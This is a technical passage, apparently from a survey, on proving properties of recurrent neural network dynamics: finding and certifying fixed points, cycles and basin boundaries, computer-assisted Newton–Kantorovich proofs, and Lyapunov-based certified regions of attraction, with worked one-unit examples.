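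These figures measure the time to find one object, not all of them. The theoretical results on speed are also limited to special cases. In one, the weights and biases are non-negative and the weights are small enough that the map contracts in every region. All candidates then lie in the same region, and the search needs at most two guesses. Such a network has only one fixed point, so this result does not cover the enumeration of several.

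Every fixed point or cycle that SCYFI reports is real, up to rounding error. The argument that it finds all of them assumes enough random restarts to sample every region. For a network with M ReLU units, a 99% chance of starting in a given region requires about 4.6 × 2^M restarts. With 20 units that is 4.8 million, whereas checking every region once requires solving about a million linear systems and is certain to succeed. The paper gives the 4.6 × 2^M formula for sampling all the regions, but with 20 units that would take about four times as many restarts. In practice SCYFI is a fast heuristic, and for small networks an exhaustive search is feasible and gives a stronger guarantee.

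No algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. Splitting each coordinate into its positive and negative parts turns the fixed-point equation into a linear complementarity problem, and deciding whether such a problem has a solution is NP-complete in general.

The network trained on the neuron has six state variables and 20 ReLU units. The paper counts 2²⁰ regions, one for each on–off pattern of the units, but 20 flat boundaries can divide a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions. Most of the patterns therefore never occur, and a complete search for fixed points would be easy. SCYFI also found a stable cycle of length 39 that corresponds to the neuron's repeated spikes. This cycle is the network's most important attractor, and a complete list of fixed points would omit it. An exhaustive search for such cycles is impossible, because even 60,460 regions give about 10¹⁸⁶ sequences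 of that length.

### Almost-linear networks

A network can also be designed to have few regions. In *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) introduced a network of M units in which only P use the ReLU function and the rest are linear, so it has at most 2^P regions, however large M is. They designed it to learn dynamical systems from recorded data, a task that often requires at least as many units as measured variables but may require few nonlinear ones. For the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos, the trained networks recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions.

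*Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* applies the same design to sequence-modelling benchmarks and a stimulus-selection task from neuroscience, and reports that operations such as gating emerge in networks whose dynamics are mostly linear. This suggests that a small P may be enough for tasks other than imitating chaotic systems.

If each region has its own symbol, a trajectory becomes a sequence of symbols. Brenner and colleagues proved that fixed points, cycles and aperiodic orbits of the network correspond to constant, repeating and non-repeating symbol sequences, provided the network is hyperbolic and does not diverge. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists other quantities an analyst can read from the sequence, such as how much time the network spends in each region and how often it switches. One can also draw a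 graph with a node for each region and an arrow for each transition.

This graph can support a safety proof only if it includes every transition the network can make. In the one-unit example with h = −0.1, a negative state always has a negative successor. A positive state has a negative successor if it is below about 0.067 and a positive one if it is larger. The complete graph therefore has every possible arrow except the one from negative to positive, which proves that a negative state never becomes positive. A graph drawn only from runs that start at 0.05 or below would also lack the arrow from positive to positive, wrongly implying that every positive state becomes negative after one step.

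Building the complete graph is feasible when P is small. The regions have flat sides and the update is affine, so linear programming can decide whether any state in one region has its successor in another. With six ReLU units, there are at most 4,096 pairs to check. Every real trajectory follows the arrows of the resulting graph, so the graph is a sound abstraction for questions about which regions the state can reach. However, it is too coarse to show that, in the example, states above 0.2 grow forever while those below do not, because this boundary lies inside the positive region.

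### Reducing a trained network

Small almost-linear networks are easy to analyse but hard to train. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) first derive a lower bound on the number of ReLU units such a network needs. Suppose it must have Q isolated fixed points, each inside a region rather than on a boundary, and I − A − WD is invertible in every relevant region. Each region then contains at most one fixed point, so the network needs at least Q regions. Since P ReLU units give at most 2^P regions, P must be at least log₂ Q.

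A piecewise-linear version of the one-bit memory replaces tanh(2x) with 2x clipped to between −1 and 1. It has three fixed points, at −1, 0 and 1, so it needs at least three regions and two ReLU units. Two units are enough, because the clipped function equals max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, 2x − 1) − 1. Other networks may need more than the minimum set by their number of fixed points, because they may also need regions without fixed points to guide their trajectories.

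Tamura and Tanaka's procedure has three stages, which they call learn, reduce and retrain.

1. Learn: train a network with more ReLU units than necessary, ten in the main experiments. Run it, record the regions it visits, and solve for the fixed point in each.
2. Reduce: choose ReLU units to make linear. Each choice removes a boundary and merges regions on either side of it. Try every combination of units, but reject any that would merge two regions with different fixed points. With ten ReLU units, this takes a median of 0.2 seconds.
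3. Retrain: start from the large network's weights and turn the chosen units gradually into linear ones over 200 training epochs or steps. During this stage, train the smaller network to match the large one's states and its pattern of active units.

They tested this on the flip-flop memory tasks and on two kinds of chaotic system, Chua and Dadras, whose trajectories wind around several centres, called scrolls. For each condition, they trained 30 networks from different random starts. The success rates below are for networks that work and reach the minimum number of regions. For Chua and Dadras, the last column gives the share of the target's fixed points that the retrained networks had in roughly the right place.

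| Task | Target fixed points | Success, direct training | Success, learn–reduce–retrain | Fixed points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| Flip-flop, 2 bits | 9 | 48% | 92% | all memories, 55% of saddles |
| Flip-flop, 3 bits | 27 | 29% | 78% | all memories, 41% of saddles |

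The procedure clearly makes small networks easier to obtain, although it still rarely succeeds on the two hardest chaotic systems. For the flip-flops, the last column covers only successful networks and compares their fixed points with a regular grid of points whose coordinates are −1, 0 or 1. A low score for saddles is not necessarily a fault, because a memory can work with its saddles off the grid. The large networks matched even fewer saddles, 37% for two bits and 28% for three, but generally made fewer errors on the task.

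The results do not show that the small network is a sound abstraction of the large one, because retraining changes the dynamics and there is no bound on how much the two networks differ. In some Chua examples, even the pattern of transitions between regions changed. Tamura and Tanaka draw the arrows in their graphs only from observed trajectories, and their procedure looks for fixed points only in visited regions. With ten ReLU units, checking all 1,024 regions would complete the fixed-point search, but relating the two networks would require a separate proof.

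### Basin boundaries

A list of attractors does not show which states lead to which attractor. The boundary between two basins is usually the stable manifold of a saddle, the set of all states that converge to the saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that traces the stable and unstable manifolds of saddles through a piecewise-linear network.

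The algorithm first uses SCYFI to find the saddles. Within a saddle's own region, the stable manifold is flat and spanned by the eigenvectors of the attracting directions. The algorithm samples points on this flat piece and runs them backwards into neighbouring regions. It fits a flat or curved piece to the points that land in each new region, then repeats from there.

Running the network backwards requires every state to have exactly one predecessor, which is not true of all ReLU networks. For this to hold, the determinant of A + WD must have the same sign in every region. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this during training by penalizing negative determinants. Applying the penalty to only 1% of the regions made the determinant positive in nearly all regions. To find a predecessor, the algorithm picks a candidate region, solves a linear equation, and checks the answer by running the network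 forwards.

They tested the method on several trained networks. One had 15 units, six of them ReLUs, and had learned to choose between two options. The algorithm traced the boundary between its two attractors. The attractors lay about 0.34 and 0.32 from this boundary, so neither choice was much easier to disturb than the other. Another network, with 25 units and six ReLUs, had learned to imitate a neuron that can either rest or spike repeatedly. Its resting state lay 1.2 from the boundary between the two behaviors, and its spiking cycle came within 2.3 of that boundary.

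In 15 or 25 dimensions, nobody can check a boundary by eye, so the researchers devised a score based on how closely trajectories approach the saddle. Points on a correctly traced manifold should approach it closely, and most random points should not. The score, which is close to 1 if the two groups separate well, was 0.95 for the choice network and 0.76 for the neuron. These scores support the method as an analytical tool, but they are averages over sampled points, and a small error in the boundary could put an unsafe state on the wrong side.

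A small extension of the one-unit example shows why boundaries are difficult even when the dynamics in each region are exact. Add a second variable y that halves at every step:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(0, z(t)) + y(t) − 0.1

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t).

The network still has two regions, with a saddle at z = 0.2, y = 0. For y up to 0.2, the basin boundary is the line z = 0.2 − y. It then enters the negative region and follows z = 0.6 − 3y until y = 0.4, where it bends again to z = 1.4 − 5y. Further bends follow at y = 0.8, 1.6 and so on, because every bend has a predecessor that is also a bend. The boundary therefore has infinitely many pieces, nearly all of them in the negative region.

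The published algorithm fits one piece per region, so in this example it would continue the line z = 0.6 − 3y and miss the later bends. The state z = −1.4, y = 0.6 lies below that line and would appear to belong to the stable point's basin, but it lies above the true boundary, and z grows without limit. Eisenmann and colleagues name other limitations, including that the algorithm can miss saddles and that the manifolds fold into fractals in chaotic systems.

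### Reach in larger networks

A computer can list every isolated fixed point of a network with about 20 ReLU units under a constant input, along with each point's exact eigenvalues. The list may still omit some attractors, because the network may also have long cycles or chaotic sets.

Beyond that size, most analyses consider only the regions a network visits. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that the number of visited regions soon levels off as trained networks get larger, so this approach may scale much better than 2^P. That helps with explaining what a network normally does, but a safety proof has to cover every region the state could reach, including those that no recorded run has entered.

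The most promising way to use exact enumeration on a world model may be to build the model's recurrent part as an almost-linear network from the start, with hundreds of linear units and perhaps ten ReLUs. This would keep the number of regions manageable, but the experiments so far involve much simpler systems than the environments Dreamer agents train in. The Dreamer agents' recurrent networks have smooth gates, so their state space does not divide into affine regions, and proving that a fixed point exists in them requires a different method.

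## Computer-assisted proofs of fixed points in smooth networks

In a network with smooth units, such as tanh units or GRU gates, an analyst has to start from an approximate fixed point found numerically. The analyst can then use a computer to prove that a true fixed point lies within a stated distance of it. Proving that a list contains every fixed point is much harder.

### Interval arithmetic

A computer usually stores numbers to about 16 digits, so nearly every operation introduces a small rounding error. Interval arithmetic keeps track of these errors by replacing each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. For example,

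[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] and [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

and the software rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. If the final interval lies entirely above 0, the true answer is positive.

The intervals can be wider than necessary. *Efficient Method for Detection of Periodic Orbits in Chaotic Maps and Flows* (Crofts, 2007) gives the example of x(x − 1) for x between 0 and 1. The rules return [−1, 0], but the true range is [−¼, 0], because the rules treat the two copies of x as if they could vary independently. Splitting the interval in half and combining the results narrows the result to [−½, 0].

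Long simulations make the problem worse. Near 0, the one-unit network doubles the width of an interval at every step, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 0.1 in 50 steps. Checking a fixed point requires only one step.

### The Newton–Kantorovich test

Let G(h) = F(h, u) − h be the change in the state over one step, which is zero exactly at the fixed points. Let c be the numerical candidate, DG the Jacobian of G, and A an approximate inverse of DG(c). *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) states the test with three bounds.

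- **Y** is at least the size of A·G(c), the residual at the candidate multiplied by A.
- **Z0** is at least the size of I − A·DG(c), which would be zero if A were the exact inverse.
- **Z2** is at least the size of A(DG(c + δ) − DG(c)) for every displacement δ up to a chosen radius r*. It measures how much the Jacobian varies near the candidate.

The test passes if Z0 + Z2 is below 1 and Y/(1 − Z0 − Z2) is at most r*. If it passes, exactly one fixed point lies within r* of the candidate, and its distance from the candidate is at most Y/(1 − Z0 − Z2).

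The proof uses the map T(h) = h − A·G(h), a simplified step of Newton's method. Its derivative, I − A·DG(h), has size at most Z0 + Z2 throughout the ball of radius r*, so T shrinks the distance between any two points in the ball to at most Z0 + Z2 times its original value. T moves the centre by at most Y, so it sends a point at distance r from the centre to a distance of at most Y + (Z0 + Z2)r. This is no more than r for any r between Y/(1 − Z0 − Z2) and r*, so T maps the ball of radius r into itself. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T leaves exactly one point in that ball unchanged. At that point A·G(h) = 0, and A is invertible because Z0 is below 1, so G(h) = 0.

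Only the three bounds need interval arithmetic. Hénot and Takayasu (2026) explain in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* that the candidate and A can come from ordinary numerical software, since a mistake in either can make the test fail but cannot produce a false theorem. They apply a version of the test to a three-variable differential equation and locate an equilibrium to within 10⁻¹⁶. They then treat an eigenvalue and its eigenvector as further unknowns and verify them in the same way, proving that the equilibrium is a saddle with one attracting and two repelling directions. The theorem can therefore include the stability that an analyst reads off a Jacobian.

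For the one-unit network with no input, G(x) = tanh(2x) − x. The candidate fixed point is 0.9575, and the radius is 0.1. The slope of G at the candidate is about −0.8336, so A = −1.2 is a good approximate inverse.

- The residual G(0.9575) lies between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, so Y = 5 × 10⁻⁶ is large enough.
- The product of −1.2 and the slope differs from 1 by less than 0.001, so Z0 = 0.001.
- The second derivative of the update never exceeds 3.08, so over a distance of 0.1 the slope changes by at most 0.308. Multiplying by 1.2 gives Z2 = 0.37.

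The sum Z0 + Z2 is 0.371, and dividing 5 × 10⁻⁶ by 1 − 0.371 = 0.629 gives about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The network therefore has exactly one fixed point between 0.8575 and 1.0575, and it lies within 0.00001 of 0.9575. The bound on Z2 is crude, since the slope changes by less than 0.08 in this range, but the test still passes easily.

The test is harder to pass at slow points. In the sentiment classifiers, the slowest direction had an eigenvalue of about 0.999, so DG has an eigenvalue of about −0.001 and A must stretch some vectors by a factor of about 1,000. If the second derivative is at most 3, then by these estimates the test passes only when the state changes by less than about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per step. The search that found those points accepted changes of 10⁻⁴ per unit. Further refinement might let some of the 500 points pass, but any that are merely slow would never pass.

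### Proving that a list is complete

The output of tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, so every fixed point of the one-unit network with no input does too. We can prove that there are only three by covering this range with intervals and determining how many fixed points each one contains. An interval contains no fixed point if the update sends every state in the interval outside it.

| States | Behaviour of the update | Fixed points |
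|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | slope always above 1.4, so tanh(2x) − x keeps rising and crosses zero at most once | one, at 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.53 | sends every state above 0.53 | none |
| 0.53 to 0.78 | sends every state above 0.78 | none |
| 0.78 to 0.9 | sends every state above 0.9 | none |
| 0.8575 to 1 | passes the Newton–Kantorovich test | one, near 0.9575 |

The network is symmetric, so the negative states have the same pattern, and there are exactly three fixed points.

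This method can also prove that a ghost is not a fixed point. With u = 0.54, the slope at the ghost is exactly 1, so DG is zero there and has no inverse. The Newton–Kantorovich test therefore fails. Its failure doesn't prove that no fixed point exists, but excluding intervals does. Each excluded interval can run from a state almost to its successor, so the proof needs about as many intervals as the network takes steps to pass through, or about twenty for the stretch from −0.75 to −0.65.

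The full proof for one unit used nine intervals. Dividing each of n units in the same way gives 9ⁿ boxes, about 3.5 billion for ten units and 10²⁴⁴ for 256. A smarter search would discard many boxes at once, but it could still have to list an enormous number of fixed points. For example, n separate copies of the one-unit network have 3ⁿ fixed points, or 59,049 for ten copies.

Connections between units also make the boxes less effective. Suppose a network has 256 units with independent random weights of variance 1.5²/256. The absolute values of the weights into one unit add up to about 19. If every state can vary by 0.2, the unit's input can vary by 3.8, which is enough to cover most of the range of tanh, so boxes of this size would exclude almost nothing.

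Crofts notes that proving a set of periodic orbits complete requires running the whole search in interval arithmetic, which is inefficient for most systems. In the thesis, Crofts instead relies on plausibility checks, such as whether the mirror image of every orbit is also on the list. The flip-flop network's list of 26 fixed points fails this kind of check.

Some networks allow a much shorter proof. For a network with bounded activations, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, as *Learning Topology and Dynamics of Large Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) shows, but the theorem doesn't determine where that point is or how many others exist. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) gives a condition on the weights under which a continuous-time network contracts and so has only one fixed point. In its simplest form, each unit's weight onto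 itself plus the absolute values of its other incoming weights must total less than 1. This is easy to check even in a large network, but a memory with two attractors can't satisfy it.

### Fixed points in random networks

Theorists have calculated how many fixed points to expect in networks with random weights. The standard model is

dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x),

where J is an N by N matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance g²/N. Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, found a sharp transition as the weights grow. Below the critical strength, g = 1, the network has one fixed point. Above it, the average number grows exponentially with N. They also found that, just above the transition, the growth rate equals the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, which suggested a close link between the number of fixed points and chaos.

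Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2024), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, confirmed the transition but found a clearly different growth rate, which agreed with their numerical searches. In their calculation, the average number of fixed points grows as e^(cN). For g = 1 + ε with small ε, c is about (2/3)⁴ε³. At g = 1.1 this is only 0.0002, so the growth would hardly show in a network of 256 units. For very strong weights, c approaches 0.264, which corresponds to about 3 × 10¹¹ fixed points for 100 units and 10²⁹ for 256.

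The average number of fixed points can be misleading if a few networks have far more than the rest. In *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025) therefore also calculate the average of the logarithm of this number, which better describes a typical network.

Stubenrauch and colleagues found that all the fixed points of a large network in the chaotic regime are unstable. They lie on a thin spherical shell around the origin, inside a second shell that contains the trajectories. The later article *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025) adds that each fixed point repels along relatively few directions, and that nearby fixed points partly attract the network's state as it passes. A complete list of the fixed points would be extremely long. Training changes the weights,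 so these counts don't carry over to trained networks, but they show how impractical it can become to list every fixed point as a network grows.

### Directional fibers

A search can cover more of the state space without dividing it into boxes. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, choose a direction and look for all states that the update moves forwards or backwards along it. This set, which they call a directional fiber, contains every fixed point, because staying still counts as a movement of length zero in any direction. For most choices of direction, the fiber consists of smooth curves, so a program can follow one and record a fixed point whenever the movement passes through zero.

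Two separate copies of the one-unit network illustrate this. With the direction (1, 2), the second unit must change by twice as much as the first everywhere on the curve. Starting from the origin, the curve passes through (0, 0.9575), (−0.9575, 0.9575), (−0.9575, 0) and (−0.9575, −0.9575). Followed the other way, it passes through the negatives of these four points, so a single curve contains all nine fixed points.

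In other networks the fiber can consist of several disconnected curves, and a program that follows one will miss the fixed points on the others. For tanh networks with an invertible weight matrix, Katz and Reggia prove a safe step size that keeps the program from jumping between curves or turning back. On one network of 64 units, their traversal found 694 fixed points that a conventional search missed, but it missed 476 that the conventional search found. Neither list was complete, so the traversal complements the conventional search.

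### Proofs for neural networks

Cyranka and colleagues used the Newton–Kantorovich test to prove that controllers can trap a simulated system in a cycle. They studied a pendulum, which has two state variables, and a pole on a moving cart, which has four. The controller must swing the pendulum or pole upright and keep it there. The controllers included short formulas, networks with 10 or 25 neurons, and deep networks with hundreds of neurons.

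A cycle of m steps is a solution of m equations, one for each step, so the test treats all m states as unknowns at once. This avoids passing intervals through a long simulation. The longest cycle they proved for one published pendulum formula has 1,870 steps, which gives 3,740 unknown numbers. The test also requires a smooth function, but ReLU units and limits on the controls introduce kinks. Their program stops with an error if an interval touches a kink, so a completed calculation also proves that the function is smooth on the intervals used.

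In the simulator used for training, that formula balanced the pendulum about as well as the deep network, with average scores of −150 and −149. When the researchers changed the simulator's numerical integration method, the formula's average fell to −703, while the deep network's was −138. They proved that the changed simulator contains cycles in which the pendulum never settles upright. For another formula, they proved such a cycle in the original simulator. A good average score therefore did not rule out permanent failure from some starting states.

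For the cart and pole, they also proved that cycles exist with a deep network that had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. In these cycles, the system oscillates slightly instead of coming to rest. The network has no memory, so the system's state still has only four variables, and the 700 hidden units add no unknowns. In a recurrent world model, every hidden unit would add an unknown at every step of the cycle.

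One proved cycle refutes the claim that the system always settles, but proving the claim would require ruling out every such cycle and every other way the system could fail to settle.

In *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics*, Kuehn and Queirolo (2022) applied a similar test to recurrent tanh networks with 2 to 400 units. They looked for Hopf bifurcations, where a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the stability boundary as a parameter changes and a cycle appears. In the 400-unit network, they found 200 bifurcations numerically and proved that 198 of them exist. Each proof involved 1,202 unknowns. However, the weights were random, and the main design has only one fixed point, at the origin, which the researchers knew in advance.

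No one seems to have published a proof of this kind for the fixed points of a trained GRU, LSTM or tanh network of any size. In *Validated computation of patterns in recurrent neural networks*, a report on the follow-up project, Queirolo estimates that validation takes at least four times as much computation as the ordinary calculation, and describes work on trained networks as unfinished. Size alone does not rule out proofs of individual fixed points. The test has already handled over a thousand unknowns, and in *Validation of Symmetry Induced Bifurcation Points in Nonlinear Diffusion Problems*, Breden, Sander and Wanner (2026) use the same approach for partial differential equations, whose states have infinitely many dimensions. For a trained network with a few hundred units, proving that a well-separated fixed point exists looks feasible now, but proving that there are no others would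 usually be infeasible.

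## Certified regions of attraction

A certified region of attraction is a set of states proved to lie inside an attractor's basin, so every state in it is guaranteed to converge to the attractor. Analysts usually obtain one by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the state reaches the attractor.

### Lyapunov functions and contraction

A Lyapunov function V for an attractor h* is continuous, equals zero at h*, and is positive at every other state in some region. Everywhere in that region except at h*, it satisfies

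V(F(h)) < V(h).

Showing that V falls throughout the region does not alone certify it, because a trajectory could leave the region and V might then stop falling. One therefore chooses a level c low enough that all states with V ≤ c form a closed and bounded set inside the region. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave, because V would have to rise. V falls everywhere in the set except at h*, so the trajectory converges to h*.

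In the one-unit network with no input, the squared distance to the upper attractor,

V(x) = (x − 0.9575)²,

is a Lyapunov function on the positive states. States between 0 and 0.9575 rise at each step and larger ones fall, and neither overshoot because tanh is an increasing function. V therefore certifies the interval from 0 to 1, with 0 itself excluded. One step takes every positive state into this interval, so the certificate covers the whole basin.

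Contraction also gives a certificate, and it requires only a bound on the slope. The slope of tanh(2x) is below 1 for x above about 0.441, so any two states in that range move closer together. Since the attractor is in that range, every state less than about 0.517 from it converges to it. The certified region is smaller than the basin because contraction is a stronger property than convergence. For example, the states 0.30 and 0.31 move to 0.537 and 0.551, which are closer to the attractor but further apart.

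### Quadratic candidates from the Jacobian

In a larger network, squared distance may fail as a Lyapunov function even very close to a stable fixed point, because a disturbance can grow before it decays. The Jacobian J gives a better candidate. For a displacement δ from the attractor, let V(δ) = δᵀPδ, where the matrix P solves the discrete Lyapunov equation

JᵀPJ − P = −I.

If all the eigenvalues of J have absolute value below 1, the only solution is

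P = I + JᵀJ + (J²)ᵀJ² + …

V is then the sum of the displacement's squared length over all future steps of the linear model. Each step removes the first term of this sum, so V decreases.

In the earlier example of such growth, where J has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), P has rows of about (5.3, 24.9) and (24.9, 269). V is constant on ellipses nearly ten times as long as they are wide. *Associative memory and dead neurons* (2024) points out that this construction does not require an energy function for the whole network.

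The candidate V is guaranteed to work only for the linear model, so a verifier must check it on the full nonlinear system. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, describe a check for continuous time, where P solves PJ + JᵀP = −Q for a chosen positive definite matrix Q. The dynamics are dδ/dt = Jδ + g(δ), where g is the nonlinear part, and V decreases wherever 2δᵀPg(δ) is smaller than δᵀQδ. Both quantities are zero at the attractor, so a verifier that allows for rounding error may report a false violation near it.

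They avoid this problem by bounding the derivative of g instead. If Dg is the Jacobian of g, it is enough that

2‖P·Dg(δ)‖ ≤ r

throughout the ellipsoid, where r is slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q. At the attractor the left side is zero and the right side is positive, which leaves a margin for rounding. For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, the solver dReal verified this condition at every state in under a millisecond.

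### Matrix inequalities for recurrent networks

*Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) certifies ellipsoids in the state space of the recurrent network itself. The method treats each unit's activation function as a straight line with an uncertain slope. If V falls for every slope in the permitted range, it also falls for the network.

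A one-dimensional example shows how this works:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(0.5x(t)).

Let s be the ratio of tanh(0.5x) to 0.5x. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 − 0.5s. A proof for all states fails if it allows any s between 0 and 1, because the factor could reach 1.2. For x strictly between about −4.93 and 4.93, s is above 0.4 and the factor is below 1. This interval is the exact basin, because its endpoints are fixed points. With several units, the ratios vary together, but the method treats them as independent and uses a single ellipsoid for all combinations, so it usually certifies less than the full basin.

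The search for the ellipsoid uses linear matrix inequalities, constraints that standard optimization software can solve. La Bella and colleagues prove that one version of their method has a solution exactly when the Jacobian at the fixed point is stable, although the ellipsoid may be tiny. Another version gives larger regions but has numerical problems on high-dimensional systems.

Their theorems assume that the fixed point is at the origin and that each unit's activation function is steepest there. A stored memory usually violates this assumption. The one-unit network's activation function, for example, is nearly flat at 0.9575 and gets steeper towards 0. The slope bounds would have to be rederived for such points.

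Matrix inequalities also require a lot of computation for large networks. With 256 state variables and 256 tanh units, the main constraint in La Bella and colleagues' method involves a 768 by 768 matrix, and the ellipsoid alone has about 33,000 unknowns. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and related methods and concludes that the certified regions are generally conservative. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) develops constraints that link successive time steps, which can make stability tests for ReLU networks less conservative.

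### Learned Lyapunov functions and their verifiers

Many basins are not close to ellipsoids, and polynomials of higher degree do not always help. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) includes a system in which every state converges to the origin but no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. A neural network, separate from the system under study, can represent more complicated functions by taking a state as input and outputting V.

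Liu, Meng and colleagues train such a network to solve Zubov's equation. In one form, this requires a function W to change along trajectories according to

dW/dt = −αω(x)(1 − W),

where α is a positive constant and ω is positive everywhere except at the attractor. The exact solution is 0 at the attractor and rises to 1 at the basin boundary. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with α = 2 and ω = x², the solution is W = x². It reaches 1 at −1 and 1, which are the true ends of the basin.

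Training reduces the error in the equation at 300,000 random states, but this guarantees nothing about the states in between. A verifier must then prove that the learned function falls throughout a region. SMT solvers such as dReal do this by searching for a violation and proving that none exists. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead encloses each operation between two linear functions and combines them into a linear bound on the whole expression over a box of states (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). If the bound is inconclusive, it cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

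Linear bounds can prove some inequalities that plain interval arithmetic cannot. Suppose we want to prove that tanh(2x) − x is positive for x between 0.2 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest x from the smallest tanh(2x), which gives a negative lower bound, 0.38 − 0.6. But tanh(2x) lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, 0.38 + 1.134(x − 0.2). Subtracting x from this line leaves at least 0.18, which proves the claim without splitting the interval.

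A learned Lyapunov function V is often unreliable close to the attractor, where V changes very little. Liu, Meng and colleagues solve this by joining an outer region certified with the learned function to an inner region certified with a quadratic one.

1. Use the Jacobian to certify an inner ellipsoid.
2. Prove that the learned function W falls at a rate of at least ε wherever it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂.
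3. Prove that every state with W at or below c₁ lies inside the ellipsoid.
4. Check that the set where W is at most c₂ does not touch the edge of the domain under study.

A trajectory that starts in the outer region then reaches the ellipsoid, where the quadratic certificate applies, within a time of (c₂ − c₁)/ε. Similarly, in the one-unit network, x rises by at least 0.049 per step between 0.05 and 0.45, so every state in that range reaches the contracting region within eight steps. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) combines the two kinds of function for noisy systems and gives a lower bound on the probability of convergence.

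Two papers handle the states near the attractor in other ways. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) adds a quadratic term to the learned function and analyses the neighbourhood of the origin separately. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so it does not prove convergence to the equilibrium itself. This weaker result may be enough for safety if a further check shows that states in the omitted neighbourhood cannot jump out of the certified set.

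### The size of certified systems

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) study discrete-time systems, which include most recurrent networks. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that V falls by a fixed fraction at each step and that the next state stays inside a chosen box. The table also lists results from Liu, Meng and colleagues, who used dReal on a laptop, so the run times are not directly comparable.

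| Study | System | State dimensions | Share of basin certified | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Meng and colleagues | Van der Pol oscillator, mild nonlinearity | 2 | 95.6% | 16 minutes |
| | Van der Pol oscillator, stronger nonlinearity | 2 | 85.1% | 7 minutes |
| | Two-machine power system | 2 | 82.5% | 56 minutes |
| | Artificial polynomial system | 10 | not reported | 6 minutes |
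| | Ten linked oscillators | 20, verified in parts | not reported | 13 hours |
| Yang, Dai and colleagues | Pendulum, full state observed | 2 | not reported | 33 seconds |
| | Pendulum, only angle observed | 4 | not reported | 94 seconds |
| | Planar quadrotor, full state observed | 6 | not reported | 1.1 hours |
| | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | not reported | 8.9 hours |

The learned function was a large improvement for the power system, where a sixth-degree polynomial certified only 18.5% of the basin. In the ten-dimensional system, however, it certified less of the basin than a quadratic function did, because the network had to be small enough to verify. The 20-dimensional result relied on splitting the system into ten weakly linked pairs of variables, a structure that a trained recurrent network may not have.

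Later work has made verification faster without greatly increasing the number of dimensions in the systems verified. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) included the verifier's bounds in training. On the largest quadrotor system tested, this made verification more than 11 times faster and the certified region 164 times larger. If the 164 refers to volume in eight dimensions, the region is only about 1.9 times wider in each direction on average.

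Certification can be difficult even for small systems. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), dReal ran for over an hour without an answer in two of four trials on an inverted pendulum. In *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026), Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada avoid searching for a Lyapunov function by requiring only that trajectories return to a set within a fixed time. This lets them certify a region from finitely many simulations, but the number needed can grow exponentially with dimension, and their examples have two or three dimensions.

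Most of these certificates concern the state of a physical system. The work of Yang, Dai and colleagues on incomplete observations is a partial exception. Their controller carries an estimate of the physical state from one step to the next and corrects it with a trained network, so the estimate acts as a small hidden state. In the lidar example, the combined state has eight dimensions, four for the estimate and four for the quadrotor.

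No one seems to have published a certificate for the separate basins of a trained GRU or LSTM with hundreds of hidden dimensions, the size of a world model's state. Volume would be a poor measure of a certified region's quality at that size, because a region that extends 90% of the way to the basin boundary in every direction fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹² of a 256-dimensional basin.

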